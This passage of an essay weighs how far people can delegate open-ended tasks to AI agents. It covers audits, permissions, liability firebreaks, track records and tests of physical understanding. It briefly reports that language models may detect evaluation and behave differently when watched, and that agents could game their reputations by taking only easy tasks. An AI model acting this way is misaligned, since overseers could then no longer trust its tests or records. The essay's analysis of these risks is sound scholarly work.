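Splitting a task can also hide what matters about it. The robot might pass every check by buying food that is fresh, cheap and on the list, but leave the residents with nothing they could make into a meal. Tomašev and colleagues describe a similar problem in security, where someone can split a harmful task into parts that each look innocent.

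Principals who cannot check a result themselves can hire an auditor, or use cryptographic methods that prove a delegate ran a particular program correctly without revealing the data. They can also ask several agents to judge the result and reward those that give the majority answer. This last method is weaker if the agents all run on the same underlying model, because they may make the same mistakes.

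Permissions limit what an agent can do when the checks fail. For routine tasks that are easy to undo, Tomašev and colleagues would give agents with good credentials standing access. For critical tasks, an agent would get access only while the task lasts, and sometimes only after a person approves. An agent that delegates part of its task to another agent should pass on only the permissions for that part. These limits also help when an outsider tricks a well-behaved agent into misusing its access.

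Accountability becomes harder to trace when agents delegate to other agents. The householder's robot might ask a shopping agent to find a supplier, which might ask a third agent to negotiate the price. The householder cannot be expected to audit all of them. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that follows or stop and ask a person for renewed authority. They also warn against putting people into the chain only to take the blame for results they cannot control. Such people would have less control than the owner of Darling's ox, who could build a fence.

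The framework still requires some understanding. When success is a matter of taste, as in designing a logo, a person has to say what they want and give repeated feedback. Tomašev and colleagues also want agents to notice when a request breaks no rule but is ambiguous enough in context to question. To do that, an agent needs at least enough common ground to know when to ask.

### Ideal agents and real ones

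The theorems assume that both parties are perfectly rational, meaning that each has consistent probabilities, updates them by Bayes' rule and always chooses the act with the highest expected value. Herrmann and colleagues admit that this rarely holds. An AI system based on a neural network may have preferences that change with the context or are circular, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea.

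They give two reasons why the results are still useful. First, an ideal can guide people who fall short of it. Second, if universal delegation requires near-perfect alignment even when the agent is rational and easy to interpret, such delegation is likely to be harder still when the agent is opaque.

The second reason supports only the negative result about universal delegation, and does not show that delegating to a real, inconsistent agent is ever wise. But the case for context-specific delegation hardly depends on the agent's rationality, because the score uses only the agent's choices. Nobody has written down a rat's utility function, but clinics can still work out what its choices are worth if they have good evidence about how it will choose. For most delegates, that evidence is a record of past performance.

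### Whether a record carries over

A track record is evidence only about conditions like those it came from. Trainers of detection dogs know this. *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research* describes how researchers often require a dog to achieve a minimum hit rate and stay below a maximum false alarm rate on a familiar smell before testing whether it can recognise a new smell, or the same smell in a new setting. In *Improving Explosive Detection Dog Performance in Sealed Parcel Searches*, 13 dogs searched rows of sealed parcels for the explosives C4 and TNT before and after a training session with parcels, and they detected more after it. Skill at recognising a smell evidently did not guarantee the best performance on a new kind of package.

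Records also provide the least evidence about rare events. Suppose the kitchen robot has worked for 300 days without a mistake. If every day was a fair and independent test, the householder can be 95% confident that it makes a mistake on fewer than about 1% of days. But if there was medicine in the fridge on only ten of those days, the record contains only ten tests of how the robot treats medicine. At the same level of confidence, it could still throw the medicine out up to 26% of the time.

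A delegate's record may also be misleading. Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent could build a good reputation by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks. A rat cannot tell which samples are tests, but Tomašev and colleagues add that language models can sometimes detect that they are being evaluated, and may behave differently when they do.

The householder could keep learning from experience whether to delegate. Herrmann and colleagues simulated a principal who repeatedly chooses between delegating and deciding alone, and gradually learns which works better. The principal usually settled on the right choice when the payoffs did not vary too much. This approach suits frequent, low-stakes decisions, such as which brand of bread to buy. It becomes less useful as the stakes rise, because one of the trials may result in the disaster the principal wanted to avoid.

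Defenders of the reliability view can reply that people should use a delegate only in conditions where someone has tested it. This is sensible advice for closed delegation, and clinics use the rats this way. It is harder to follow in open delegation, where people often let the delegate choose the means because they cannot foresee what it will encounter. The principal then needs either a delegate that can recognise unfamiliar conditions or limits that keep the harm from its mistakes acceptable.

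### Who has to understand the task

Somebody has to decide which conditions count as familiar. To use the rats, the clinics need people who know what tuberculosis is and which patients to test. Researchers have found that the rats respond to compounds that the tuberculosis bacterium gives off but not to those from similar bacteria, which helps explain why the method works. A person who relies on the forecaster about rain but not about bananas has to know roughly what forecasters study.

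This objection shows that a good record cannot replace understanding everywhere, because if nobody had the understanding, nobody could tell what the record measured. It does not show that the delegate needs the understanding. As with corporations, it can be enough that someone in the arrangement has it.

Delegation can also weaken this understanding. Tomašev and colleagues point out that when AI agents do the routine work, people get less practice and may lose the ability to do the task or to judge whether an agent has done it well. People then have to handle the difficult cases without the preparation that routine work would have given them. A householder who has not looked in the fridge for a year might not notice that the robot's choices had been getting worse. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that principals should sometimes give people tasks that an agent could do more efficiently, to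 maintain their skills. This uses up some of the time that delegation saves, and it can only preserve skills that people already have, so it doesn't help when an agent does work that no person has ever been able to do or judge.

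## The case that AI is a tool and not a partner

On the tool view, only the user needs to understand the task and the tool, as a carpenter does when using a saw. If AI agents are tools in this sense, the householder only has to know what the kitchen robot does and when it goes wrong. The robot does not have to share the householder's ideas about food or ownership.

Defenders of this view often run together four claims that need different kinds of support:

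- Things that people design for their own purposes cannot be parties to a collaboration.
- Calling AI a partner hides who is responsible for what it does.
- People do better with powerful tools that they control.
- AI belongs with technologies such as print, markets and electricity rather than with minds.

The first claim is about concepts, the second is moral, the third is about design and the fourth is about classification. Someone could accept any one of them and reject the rest.

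### Whether a designed thing can collaborate

Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023), in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, argue that collaboration requires parties of similar status, capable of comparable intentional action, moral agency or moral responsibility. Current AI systems do not meet this condition. The paper describes the relationship between people and machines as heteronomy, or rule by another. A machine may have considerable independence in how it pursues a goal, but at least one person always chooses the goal.

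That person may not be the one who uses the machine. Evans and her co-authors expect that employers will own and operate most people's AI "co-workers", so they see workplace AI as mainly an extension of capital. Similarly, a supermarket could give away the kitchen robot and set it to prefer the supermarket's own brands. A householder who thought of the robot as a flatmate with good intentions would be slow to ask whose interests it served.

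The information scientist Chirag Shah reaches the same conclusion for different reasons. In *Oil and Water* (2025), he finds three differences between people and AI that a better interface could not remove. AI systems process patterns without experiencing the uncertainty that leads people to look for information. They produce an answer in milliseconds and then start afresh, while people's understanding develops over time. Unlike people, they also have no stake in the result.

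The point about time no longer fits AI agents well. An agent that works for hours, looks things up and changes its plan when something fails has a process, whether or not it experiences anything. The other two differences may be real, but they don't show that delegated work will go badly, since a robot can correctly leave the flatmate's medicine in the fridge without feeling any anxiety about it.

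If Evans and her co-authors are right about the word "collaboration", open delegation to an AI agent is never a joint activity, and one premise of the common-ground argument is false. However, the case for common ground can rest on what open instructions require, whether or not delegation counts as collaboration. The robot still has to work out which milk is "the usual milk". Evans and her co-authors grant that machines can choose their own means, which is the feature of open delegation that makes background knowledge necessary.

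Requiring similar status is also strict. A parent and a four-year-old baking a cake are unequal in competence and responsibility, but most people would say they are baking it together. Klein and colleagues had this kind of unequal participation in mind when they compared future agents to young children.

### Who answers for the result

Shah and Lynda Tamine combined the conceptual and moral claims in a December 2025 article on how people look for information. They write that the metaphor of human-AI collaboration misrepresents what happens and "obscures critical issues of agency, accountability, and labor" (quoted in Shneiderman, 2026, *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI*).

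Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* explains that responsibility seems less clear when people say a system "decided" something than when they say a company configured, tested and released a model with known limitations. "The robot decided to throw out the medicine" seems to leave nothing more to explain, while "the manufacturer never tested the robot on medicine, and the householder gave it unrestricted access to the fridge" identifies two parties who could have acted differently.

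Sarkar (2023), in *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, is more concerned with credit than with blame. He argues that describing AI use as "collaboration" credits an AI system with work that people did, and hides an often exploitative arrangement between the producers and consumers of AI. He sees this practice as the latest episode in a long history of taking credit from workers in the Global South. Richter and Schwabe (2025), in *There is no AI in Team*, add that AI often works in the background of shared software, where team members may find it hard to tell which contributions came from a person.

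These are good reasons to be careful with the word "partner". They don't bear directly on what an agent must understand, because a company can be fully responsible for an agent whether the agent interprets instructions well or badly.

People can describe AI as a collaborator and still hold humans responsible for harm. According to *Instrumental Robots*, the philosopher Sven Nyholm argues that current AI has "supervised agency", which he considers a way of acting together with people. Nyholm uses theories of shared responsibility to work out which people should answer for harm involving AI, assuming that the AI cannot. *Beyond ethics and aesthetics* finds that in art, where some writers describe AI as a creative partner, the human remains mainly accountable even when the system seems partly autonomous.

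Treating the human and the machine separately can also miss wrongs. *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents* points out that actions that are each correct can add up to a bad result if neither party monitors the other. Suppose the householder switches off the fridge to defrost it, knowing that the robot moves food to a cool box when the temperature rises. The robot moves the food but leaves the flatmate's shelf alone, because the householder once told it to. The medicine on that shelf spoils, even though both followed a sensible rule. An investigator who asked only whether the tool had worked as designed would find nothing wrong.

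### Supertools and control panels

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman bases his case on what helps users. In his view, only people have goals and intentions, and any computing machine is "just a tool (or a supertool)". He thinks the word "agent" has encouraged people to see computers as human-like, and proposes a different kind of interface to correct this.

Shneiderman would let people begin with a request in ordinary language, but the system would respond with a control panel of buttons, sliders and checkboxes suited to the request. People could then recognise what they want instead of having to recall it. His example is ChatGPT, which has 25 built-in styles that most users have never heard of and so never ask for. Airline and hotel websites already use such panels and make most choices easy to reverse.

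If a householder asks the kitchen robot to "keep the kitchen stocked", the panel might show a monthly budget, a list of brands, a choice between throwing out old food and setting it aside, and a box marked "leave other residents' things alone". A householder who would never have thought to mention the flatmate might tick that box at once. The panel makes part of an open-ended instruction specific without requiring the robot to understand ownership.

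Someone still has to understand the kitchen, however, because the panel contains only what its designer thought to include. If nobody foresaw medicine in a fridge, the panel will have no box for it. Shneiderman suggests that AI could set the defaults, adjust the panel to the context and make recommendations, which would help with unusual kitchens. But an AI system that chooses which questions to ask the householder needs some grasp of what matters in a kitchen, which is much of what the common-ground view requires.

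Panels also suit some tasks better than others. A flight booking has a limited number of choices, all known to the airline in advance, while work that lasts for days keeps producing choices that nobody listed at the start. Ryen White, whose work on AI agents Shneiderman discusses, sees an advantage in agents because users no longer have to break a large task into parts. After Shneiderman's talk, White agreed that people should stay in control but asked how they could do so as AI takes on long and complex tasks.

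Shneiderman believes that his interface would lead more people to attempt ambitious work. Shah suggested testing this with a competition to build a search interface that is measurably better for learning than an empty text box. Shah accepts "just a tool" as a description of what AI is, but he had a reservation about the phrase because he thinks that AI systems, unlike hammers, change what their users think they know and weaken their motivation to learn. He preferred "supertool", a word he wished he had used himself.

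### Print, markets and electricity

The best-known argument for classifying AI as a tool is *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*. The paper argues that it is a mistake to see large AI models primarily as intelligent agents. It compares them to print, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot to help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

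The most useful comparison for delegating to an AI agent is relying on a market. The price of milk summarises a large amount of information about farms, feed, fuel and demand, and a shopper can act on the price without knowing any of it. The market does not understand what milk is or what the shopper values. People therefore already get almost all their food through a system with which they share no understanding.

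Relying on markets can also go wrong, because a price leaves out most of what it summarises. It omits the harm from carbon emissions, for example, unless a government adds a tax. Before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks reduced the economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to housing, where the instability behind the crisis was building up. Societies responded to such failures by creating more institutions, such as editors, peer review and libel law for print, and deposit insurance for banking. If AI models are like markets, print and banking, people can rely on them without a shared understanding, but only with many human institutions to guard against their failures.

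Farrell and colleagues add that large models work best in situations that are common in their training data and worst in rare or new ones. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi note that a model may give no signal that it is in an unfamiliar situation. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the classification against the common-ground view. The most defensible version of that view requires an agent to recognise when it should check with the principal, and a model that gives no such signal lacks that ability.

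Farrell and Shalizi also doubt that AI can take over the work of officials, because much of that work is choosing between goals with no common measure. In the first half of the twentieth century, the US War Production Board had to weigh the needs of the war against those of civilians. Farrell and Shalizi quote the computer scientist Benjamin Recht: "you can't optimize a trade-off." Smaller tasks raise the same problem. The householder's instruction involves unstated trade-offs between cost and health, or between a tidy fridge and the flatmate's feelings. Someone has to settle them, and if the tool does so without telling the householder, it has chosen on the householder's behalf.

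The comparison with libraries and markets fits a model that answers questions better than it fits an agent that acts. An agent can order milk, detect that the delivery is late and try another shop, which a library catalogue cannot do. Farrell and colleagues set aside robotics, where some systems are designed to perceive the world, act on it and revise their picture of it. In 2025, however, they judged such systems to be very far from human abilities.

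*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, classes AI with electricity and the internet, as a tool "that we can and should remain in control of". They mean this as a description of current AI, a prediction about its future and advice about how to treat it. They expect AI's economic effects to take decades and people's jobs to consist increasingly of controlling AI.

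*AI is not normal technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor infer too much about what AI is from the pace of its effects. Electricity took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign them around production lines. AI agents could spread just as slowly without being as easy to control as an electric motor. The advice to keep people in control can still be good even if AI is not a normal technology, since people may have more reason to keep control of something unlike earlier tools.

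### AI for people, not as a person

Mustafa Suleyman objects to building machines that pass for people. In *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming*, Suleyman (2025) predicts that developers will soon be able to build systems that show every outward sign of consciousness without being conscious. He sees no evidence that current models are conscious, but he worries that many people will believe AI is conscious, become attached to it and campaign for its rights, which would distract from the welfare of people and animals. He therefore wants companies to build AI "for people; not to be a person".

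In a passage from the essay that Willison (2025) quotes, Suleyman turns this into rules for designers. He writes that an AI system should present itself only as AI. It should not claim to have feelings such as shame, guilt or jealousy, to suffer, or to want to live independently of people.

These rules are compatible with a great deal of shared understanding. A robot could avoid breaking vases because it has the counterpart to guilt that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed, without claiming to feel bad. Suleyman also accepts the case for open delegation. He writes that an agent becomes less useful the more sub-goals its user has to specify in advance, and that a good agent will break up ambiguous goals by itself and react to obstacles.

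This leaves a tension in Suleyman's position. His list of ingredients for a seemingly conscious system includes memory, planning, goal-setting and the freedom to use tools without constant approval. A long open-ended task needs most of these, and he calls them desirable if developers handle them well. The better an agent is at such tasks, the more it will seem like a person, even if it never claims to be one. A rule about what the agent may say about itself can only partly prevent this.

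### What the user would have to know

If only the user understands the world, the user may need to understand a lot about it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool sold by the company Epic to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed highly accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Among other things, the tool used whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. This was an excellent clue in the test data, but in a hospital it meant that the tool depended on the diagnosis it was supposed to provide.

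A doctor who understood sepsis perfectly could not have learned this from the tool's alerts, because it required knowing how the developers had built the tool. The sepsis tool was also simpler than an AI agent, since it did one job and took no action of its own. Narayanan and Kapoor think that methods for auditing such tools will improve, and according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), they have since co-written a proposal to measure the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy. That would help users, who cannot tell from an average score whether a tool's mistakes follow a pattern they could learn to avoid.

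In offices, people mainly discuss AI as a practical tool, which suits the expectation that professionals control their own work. *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) notes that this fits poorly with systems whose workings their users cannot see. Calling such a system a tool does not make it predictable, though people might still learn to predict it.

There is also reason to doubt that the understanding could be entirely one-sided. Chai and Railton cite a principle from control theory that an effective regulator of a process needs a model of that process. A householder who controls a kitchen robot therefore needs a model of the robot, and the robot needs a model of the kitchen it regulates, including the people who eat there. A thermostat needs only a single number because it regulates only temperature. A robot that looks after more of a household's life has to represent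 more of that life, though it can do this without sharing the residents' values.

### Agency in degrees

Defenders of the tool view often treat agency as something a system either has or lacks. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI is not an agent, AI is a tool* reserves agency for beings that act with forethought and intention, regulate their own behaviour and reflect on themselves. By this standard, neither the kitchen robot nor a hammer is an agent.

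Chai and Railton prefer to describe agency along seven dimensions, which a system can have to varying degrees. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of them. A sponge larva has no proper nervous system, but it can swim towards light, dodge threats and find a place to settle. They see little reason to deny that the larva is a limited kind of agent, or that a robot vacuum cleaner is. The table applies their dimensions to a similar vacuum cleaner and to the kitchen robot.

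| Dimension | Robot vacuum cleaner | Kitchen robot |
|---|---|---|
| Representing its surroundings and its options | A map of the room and the level of dust | The food in the kitchen, who eats it and where to buy more |
| Having goals | A clean floor | A stocked kitchen |
| Assigning expected values to actions | Hardly any | Compares a cheap shop with one that delivers today |
| Making decisions | Switches itself on or off | Picks another brand when the usual one has sold out |
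| Planning and monitoring itself | Checks the floor from time to time | Orders before guests arrive, then checks the delivery |
| Learning from results | Learns the room by wandering around it | Buys less yoghurt after some goes to waste |
| Acting without outside control | Within one room | With a payment card, while everyone is out |

The vacuum cleaner's owner can treat it as a tool and lose nothing. The kitchen robot differs from a tool in several ways, most importantly because it interprets a goal and chooses the means. Chai and Railton give the example of a driverless taxi, which would be useless if passengers had to specify its every action. Someone who knows everything about how a hammer works can predict what it will do, but knowing how the robot works would not tell the householder what it will do about a delivery that arrives half-frozen, because that depends on how it interprets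 the instruction.

Evans and her co-authors could answer that people still choose the ends. Chai and Railton agree that this is true of most current systems, where people set the goals and the system chooses only sub-goals and plans. But sub-goals can matter as much as goals. A robot told to keep the kitchen stocked for less money might adopt the sub-goal of stopping the flatmate from eating the householder's food, an end that no person chose. Chai and Railton add that nothing in the idea of agency requires goals to come from outside, so systems could come to set their own.

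Having more agency does not make a robot a partner. Chai and Railton say that chatbots have no unified self, consciousness or emotion, and that they only simulate qualities such as supportiveness. A system can therefore score highly on all seven dimensions and still lack what Evans and her co-authors require of a collaborator. Someone about to delegate a task can learn more from the robot's scores on those dimensions than from the label "tool" or "partner", because the scores indicate how much the robot will have to interpret, and so how much harm a misunderstanding could do.

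### Whether working together improves the results

Researchers call it complementarity when a person with AI support does better than either the person or the AI alone. Suppose a doctor is right about 80 cases in 100 and an AI system is right about 90. If the two together are right about 87, the AI has helped the doctor, but the hospital would have done better to use the AI alone. Complementarity would require a joint score above 90.

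*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The combinations fell short of that standard on tasks that involved making a decision, and did significantly better on tasks that involved creating something. They tended to exceed it when the person was better than the AI at the task, and to fall short when the AI was better.

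The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and in nearly all of them a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. They tested how well people take advice from older systems, which is quite different from giving an agent a goal and leaving it unsupervised. The result could also support either side, since a defender of common ground could blame the losses on a lack of mutual understanding, and a defender of the tool view could blame them on users who did not know when to rely on the tool. But it does count against the assumption that work improves whenever a person keeps the final say.

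An average score also leaves out the time and effort that teamwork takes. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) criticises complementarity as a measure because it compares accuracy after the event and ignores what the gain required. If the doctor and the AI reached 91 together, they would count as complementary even if the one extra correct diagnosis took the doctor a week. The paper proposes treating past complementarity as one piece of evidence that a particular person and system are reliable together for a particular task. On this approach, the householder and the robot need a good record together, and a new householder could not simply rely on that record.

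Experiments on the terms used to describe AI have mostly not tested whether it is a tool or a partner. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* studied how the metaphor used to describe an AI system affects people's attitudes to it. Metaphors that suggested competence and warmth made people more eager to try the system, but their intention to adopt it fell rapidly as the suggested competence rose. People may expect too much of a system described impressively and then give up on it. A company that sells its agent as an expert colleague might attract customers and then lose them.

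These findings are about willingness to use a system and do not show whether the work gets better. To test that, researchers would have to give people the same agent labelled as a "tool" or a "teammate" and score the results. They would also have to vary the agent's behaviour separately, for example by having it state its assumptions or ask about doubtful cases, because an agent's label need not match its behaviour. A robot sold as an appliance could still ask whose medicine is in the fridge.

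## What tests show about AI's physical, social and moral understanding

On the common-ground view, an AI agent must understand the world at least well enough to know when to ask. Experiments can partly answer whether agents do, and the results differ widely between physical, social and moral understanding. The tests measure two things that are easy to confuse: how often a system is right, which matters most on the reliability view, and how closely its judgments match people's, which matters a great deal on the common-ground view.

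### Growing up and scaling up

In *Language Is Not All You Need*, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum (2026) doubts that AI systems will come to understand the world as people do just by learning to predict more text. He contrasts "scaling up" with "growing up". Companies that scale up start with a simple mechanism for learning patterns and hope that reasoning, social understanding and morality will emerge from it. He argues that brains start with the ability to model their surroundings and choose actions. Mice do this without language and with brains about a thousand times smaller than ours. In people, language comes later and makes this ability far more powerful.

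Tenenbaum thinks this difference explains why AI's abilities are so uneven. Test scores go out of date quickly, but in December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got every question right on one of the hardest American high-school mathematics contests and scored less than 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders.

His own approach gives a machine something like a video game's physics engine. To judge whether a tower of blocks will fall, a program reconstructs the scene in three dimensions and simulates the next few moments. It repeats this with slightly different guesses about where the blocks are. If the tower falls in 15 of 20 runs, the program puts the chance of a fall at 75%. The program needs no training on towers, and it can also estimate whether more red or yellow blocks will land on the floor if someone bumps the table. Its answers closely match people's.

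Luca Schulze Buschoff and colleagues showed similar towers to AI models that accept pictures and text. According to Tenenbaum, the models could name the colours of the blocks but struggled to match people's judgments about which towers were stable. *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (2023), an early version of the study, included GPT-4V, which is now several generations old. Tenenbaum and his colleagues matched people's judgments much more closely by using a language model only to translate a description of the blocks into code, and leaving the physics to the simulation.

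The weakness of this approach is that people have had to write at least part of the simulation for each subject. Tenenbaum's group is now working on systems that build a small model of each new situation themselves. One prototype estimates how strong athletes are from the results of some canoe races. When it is given unexpected information, such as that one athlete raced with a stomach virus, its revised estimates are closer to people's than a language model's are. Tenenbaum calls the work preliminary. It shows that one kind of machine can reason about blocks and races much as people do, but it doesn't rule out other kinds eventually doing so too.

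### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

A machine can also predict accurately without learning why things happen. The astronomer Johannes Kepler could predict a planet's path because he had found that orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by gravity, which also applied to problems that Kepler's geometry could not address. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether an AI model is more like Kepler or Newton.

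They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of where planets would go next were almost perfect. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. The correct law is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The model's answers implied a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not depend on distance at all. When Vafa and colleagues gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered the correct law every time.

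Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello. Many sequences of moves lead to the same board, so a model that keeps track of the board should treat those sequences alike. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained models on a few examples and looked at how the models labelled the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer that had already learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, and one that had never seen the game scored 0.71. When they asked a trained model to reconstruct the board, its version often had pieces wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves, which was all the model's task required.

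Good performance on a single task doesn't necessarily show broader understanding. A kitchen robot could know enough about a fridge to restock it, but not enough to work out what would happen if the fridge broke down.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to choices in the model's design. The original model sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring bins were close together, so it never learned the accurate map of space it needed to work out distances, let alone gravity. Liu and colleagues gave their model ordinary coordinates and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. It then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it could no longer fit a whole curve and instead learned to represent forces, as Newton did.

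All of these changes are simple, and none gives the model the law of gravity. But the researchers knew in advance that a planet's motion depends only on its recent past. Designers who did not know what they were looking for would find it harder to choose the right limits. Both papers also studied small models trained only on orbits or games, so they show what can go wrong when a machine learns by prediction, not what the largest models understand.

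### The same score for different reasons

*Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared people with video models on 1,200 short clips. Each clip showed the first second and a half of an event, such as a ball rolling towards a ramp, and the task was to predict whether two of the objects would touch. The best model, V-JEPA2, was right 73.2% of the time, compared with 74.2% for people.

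But the model and the people were often right about different clips. The majority answer among versions of the model differed from the majority answer among people on 26.4% of clips. Each clip had only two possible answers, so exactly one of the majorities was right whenever they differed. When Li and colleagues randomly split the people into two groups, the groups' majorities differed on only 4.8% of clips.

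| Type of scene | V-JEPA2 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Linked objects | 75.6% | 63.8% |
| Towers | 80.3% | 75.5% |
| Dominoes | 58.2% | 68.7% |
| Rolling and sliding | 75.9% | 87.7% |

People did better than the model on dominoes and rolling objects, where it helps to imagine how events will unfold, while the model did better where the arrangement of objects reveals more about the outcome. Li and colleagues think the model relies more on regularities in the visible scene than on simulating what comes next, though their evidence is correlational. Comparing majority answers also makes people look more uniform than they are, because averaging about 50 people hides how much individuals disagree.

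V-JEPA2's score on towers shows how much results depend on the model and the test. After training on labelled clips, it did better than people on towers, the example Tenenbaum used to show what AI lacks, but its judgments of the clips still differed from people's.

### Chain reactions

The largest current models do poorly on a harder test of the same kind. *DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) tested 30 models, including some of the newest from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on drawings of chain reactions. In each drawing, someone pushes a ball that may set off dominoes, pendulums, seesaws and other mechanisms, and the model has to predict which people in the picture will be hit.

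The drawings come in pairs that differ in one small measurement. In one pair, a ball drops into the bucket of a seesaw that has spikes on its underside. If the counterweight on the other arm is 1.25 squares wide, the seesaw tips and the spikes hit the person below, but if it is 1.5 squares wide, nothing happens. Anyone who gives the same answer for both drawings about whether the person is hit will be right half the time, so a score of 50% shows no skill.

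| Model | Right about the deciding person, without help | Everything right in both drawings, without help | Right about the deciding person, given the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 72% | 34% | 82% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 71% | 34% | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 70% | 34% | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 69% | 24% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 13% | 91% |

These figures come from a set of 124 drawings. On the full set of 854, the best models reached 75% and 40% without help.

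Ferrara also tested where the models go wrong. Replacing the picture with exact coordinates in text hardly helped the three Claude models he tried it on, so misreading the picture was not the main problem. The models could use the number that mattered when given it, but did not work it out themselves. Telling Opus 5.5 which step decided the outcome raised its score from 59% to only 65%, while writing out the calculation for that step raised it to 91%.

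They also showed little uncertainty. Four Claude models that answered the full set were highly confident about the deciding person in 63–76% of drawings but were right in only about 60% of those. This may matter more for delegation than the errors themselves, because a confident agent is unlikely to ask.

The test is deliberately hard. Every pair is close to a tipping point, and the written calculation includes quantities, such as the speed of a ball, that a still picture cannot show. The results show that a model's fluent description of a scene is poor evidence that its prediction is correct. But Ferrara did not test people, who might also miss a difference of a quarter of a square on a counterweight, so the results do not show that models understand ordinary scenes worse than people do.

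### Robots in cluttered homes

A kitchen robot also has to act on what it understands. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026) tested five general-purpose robot control systems in simulated homes on abilities that children develop early. None succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task.

| Task | Best success rate |
|---|---|
| Pick up an object surrounded by clutter | 18% |
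| Pick up an object hidden under something | 14% |
| Pick up an object shut in a drawer or other container | 0% |
| Pick up an object by the right part, such as a hot pan by its handle | 27% |
| Stack blocks so that the larger ones support the smaller | 0.2% |
| Find a ball after watching a mug drop over it | 0.3% |

A planning program with full information about each scene completed all of these tasks, so they were possible. When five or more objects were near the target, the robots' success rate fell by more than half, mostly because they went for the wrong object.

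Designers could remove the causes of some of these failures. The systems did badly with the ball and the mug because their design did not let them use what they had seen earlier. All five had also trained on the same collection of robot recordings, in which hidden objects are rare. In clutter, a system that combined a separate planner with a vision-language model, which takes in both pictures and text, did nearly twice as well as the best of the five.

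Putting a leading AI model in control of the robot helps to a limited extent. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), Astra completed 76 of 182 manipulation tasks and Fable completed 45. When asked to sit down on a target in simulation, Astra found the target in six episodes, and in five it got within 20 centimetres and tried to sit, but it never succeeded. A low score on a robot test can come from a lack of bodily skill or a lack of understanding. Here, Astra seems to have lacked the skill to sit more than an understanding of what sitting is.

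Progress is fast, though. In September 2026, the robotics company Figure reported that its humanoid robots had completed 56% of trials in 30 homes they had never entered. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the success rate was 9% without training on recordings of human behaviour. The standard was strict, since a robot tidying a living room had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, and any safety intervention by a person counted as a failure. But the test covered only tidying, folding towels and making beds. The homes and objects were new to the robots, but Figure had trained them on the same three chores elsewhere, according to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a report on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

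Restocking a kitchen is much more open-ended. According to the survey *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), the manufacturer of the humanoid home robot NEO sells it with remote supervision by a company expert for chores it cannot yet do alone. For now, a person watching through a household robot's cameras supplies some of the understanding it needs.

### Whether concepts converge

These tests leave open whether machines divide the world into the same things as people, which is the question behind concept alignment. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues argue that as AI models improve, they converge on a shared representation of reality. A model trained only on images and one trained only on text both learn about the same world, so the first should come to place photographs of cats close to photographs of dogs and far from photographs of lorries,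 and the second should do the same with the words.

Huh and colleagues tested whether image models and language models represent the same things in similar ways. Using pictures with captions, they checked whether the pictures an image model placed closest together were also the ones whose captions a language model placed closest together. The overlap was greater for better language models, but even the best match scored only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers leave open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with most of the difference still to explain.

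In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a 2026 reply, Fabio Gröger and colleagues point out that larger models can score as more similar because of their size alone. When they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. The models' representations still tended to match on which things are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. That would be enough for many errands, since a robot that represents butter and margarine as neighbours will make sensible substitutions. It is less reassuring when the distance matters, as it does between the requested medicine and a similar one.

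Machines can also converge with one another without converging with people. Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues addressed this in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (*Nature*, 2025), using a task in which people pick the odd one out of three pictures. People usually group things by what they are, while image models often group them by superficial features such as texture or background. The researchers trained one model on people's choices, used it to generate a much larger set of human-like choices, and trained other models on those.

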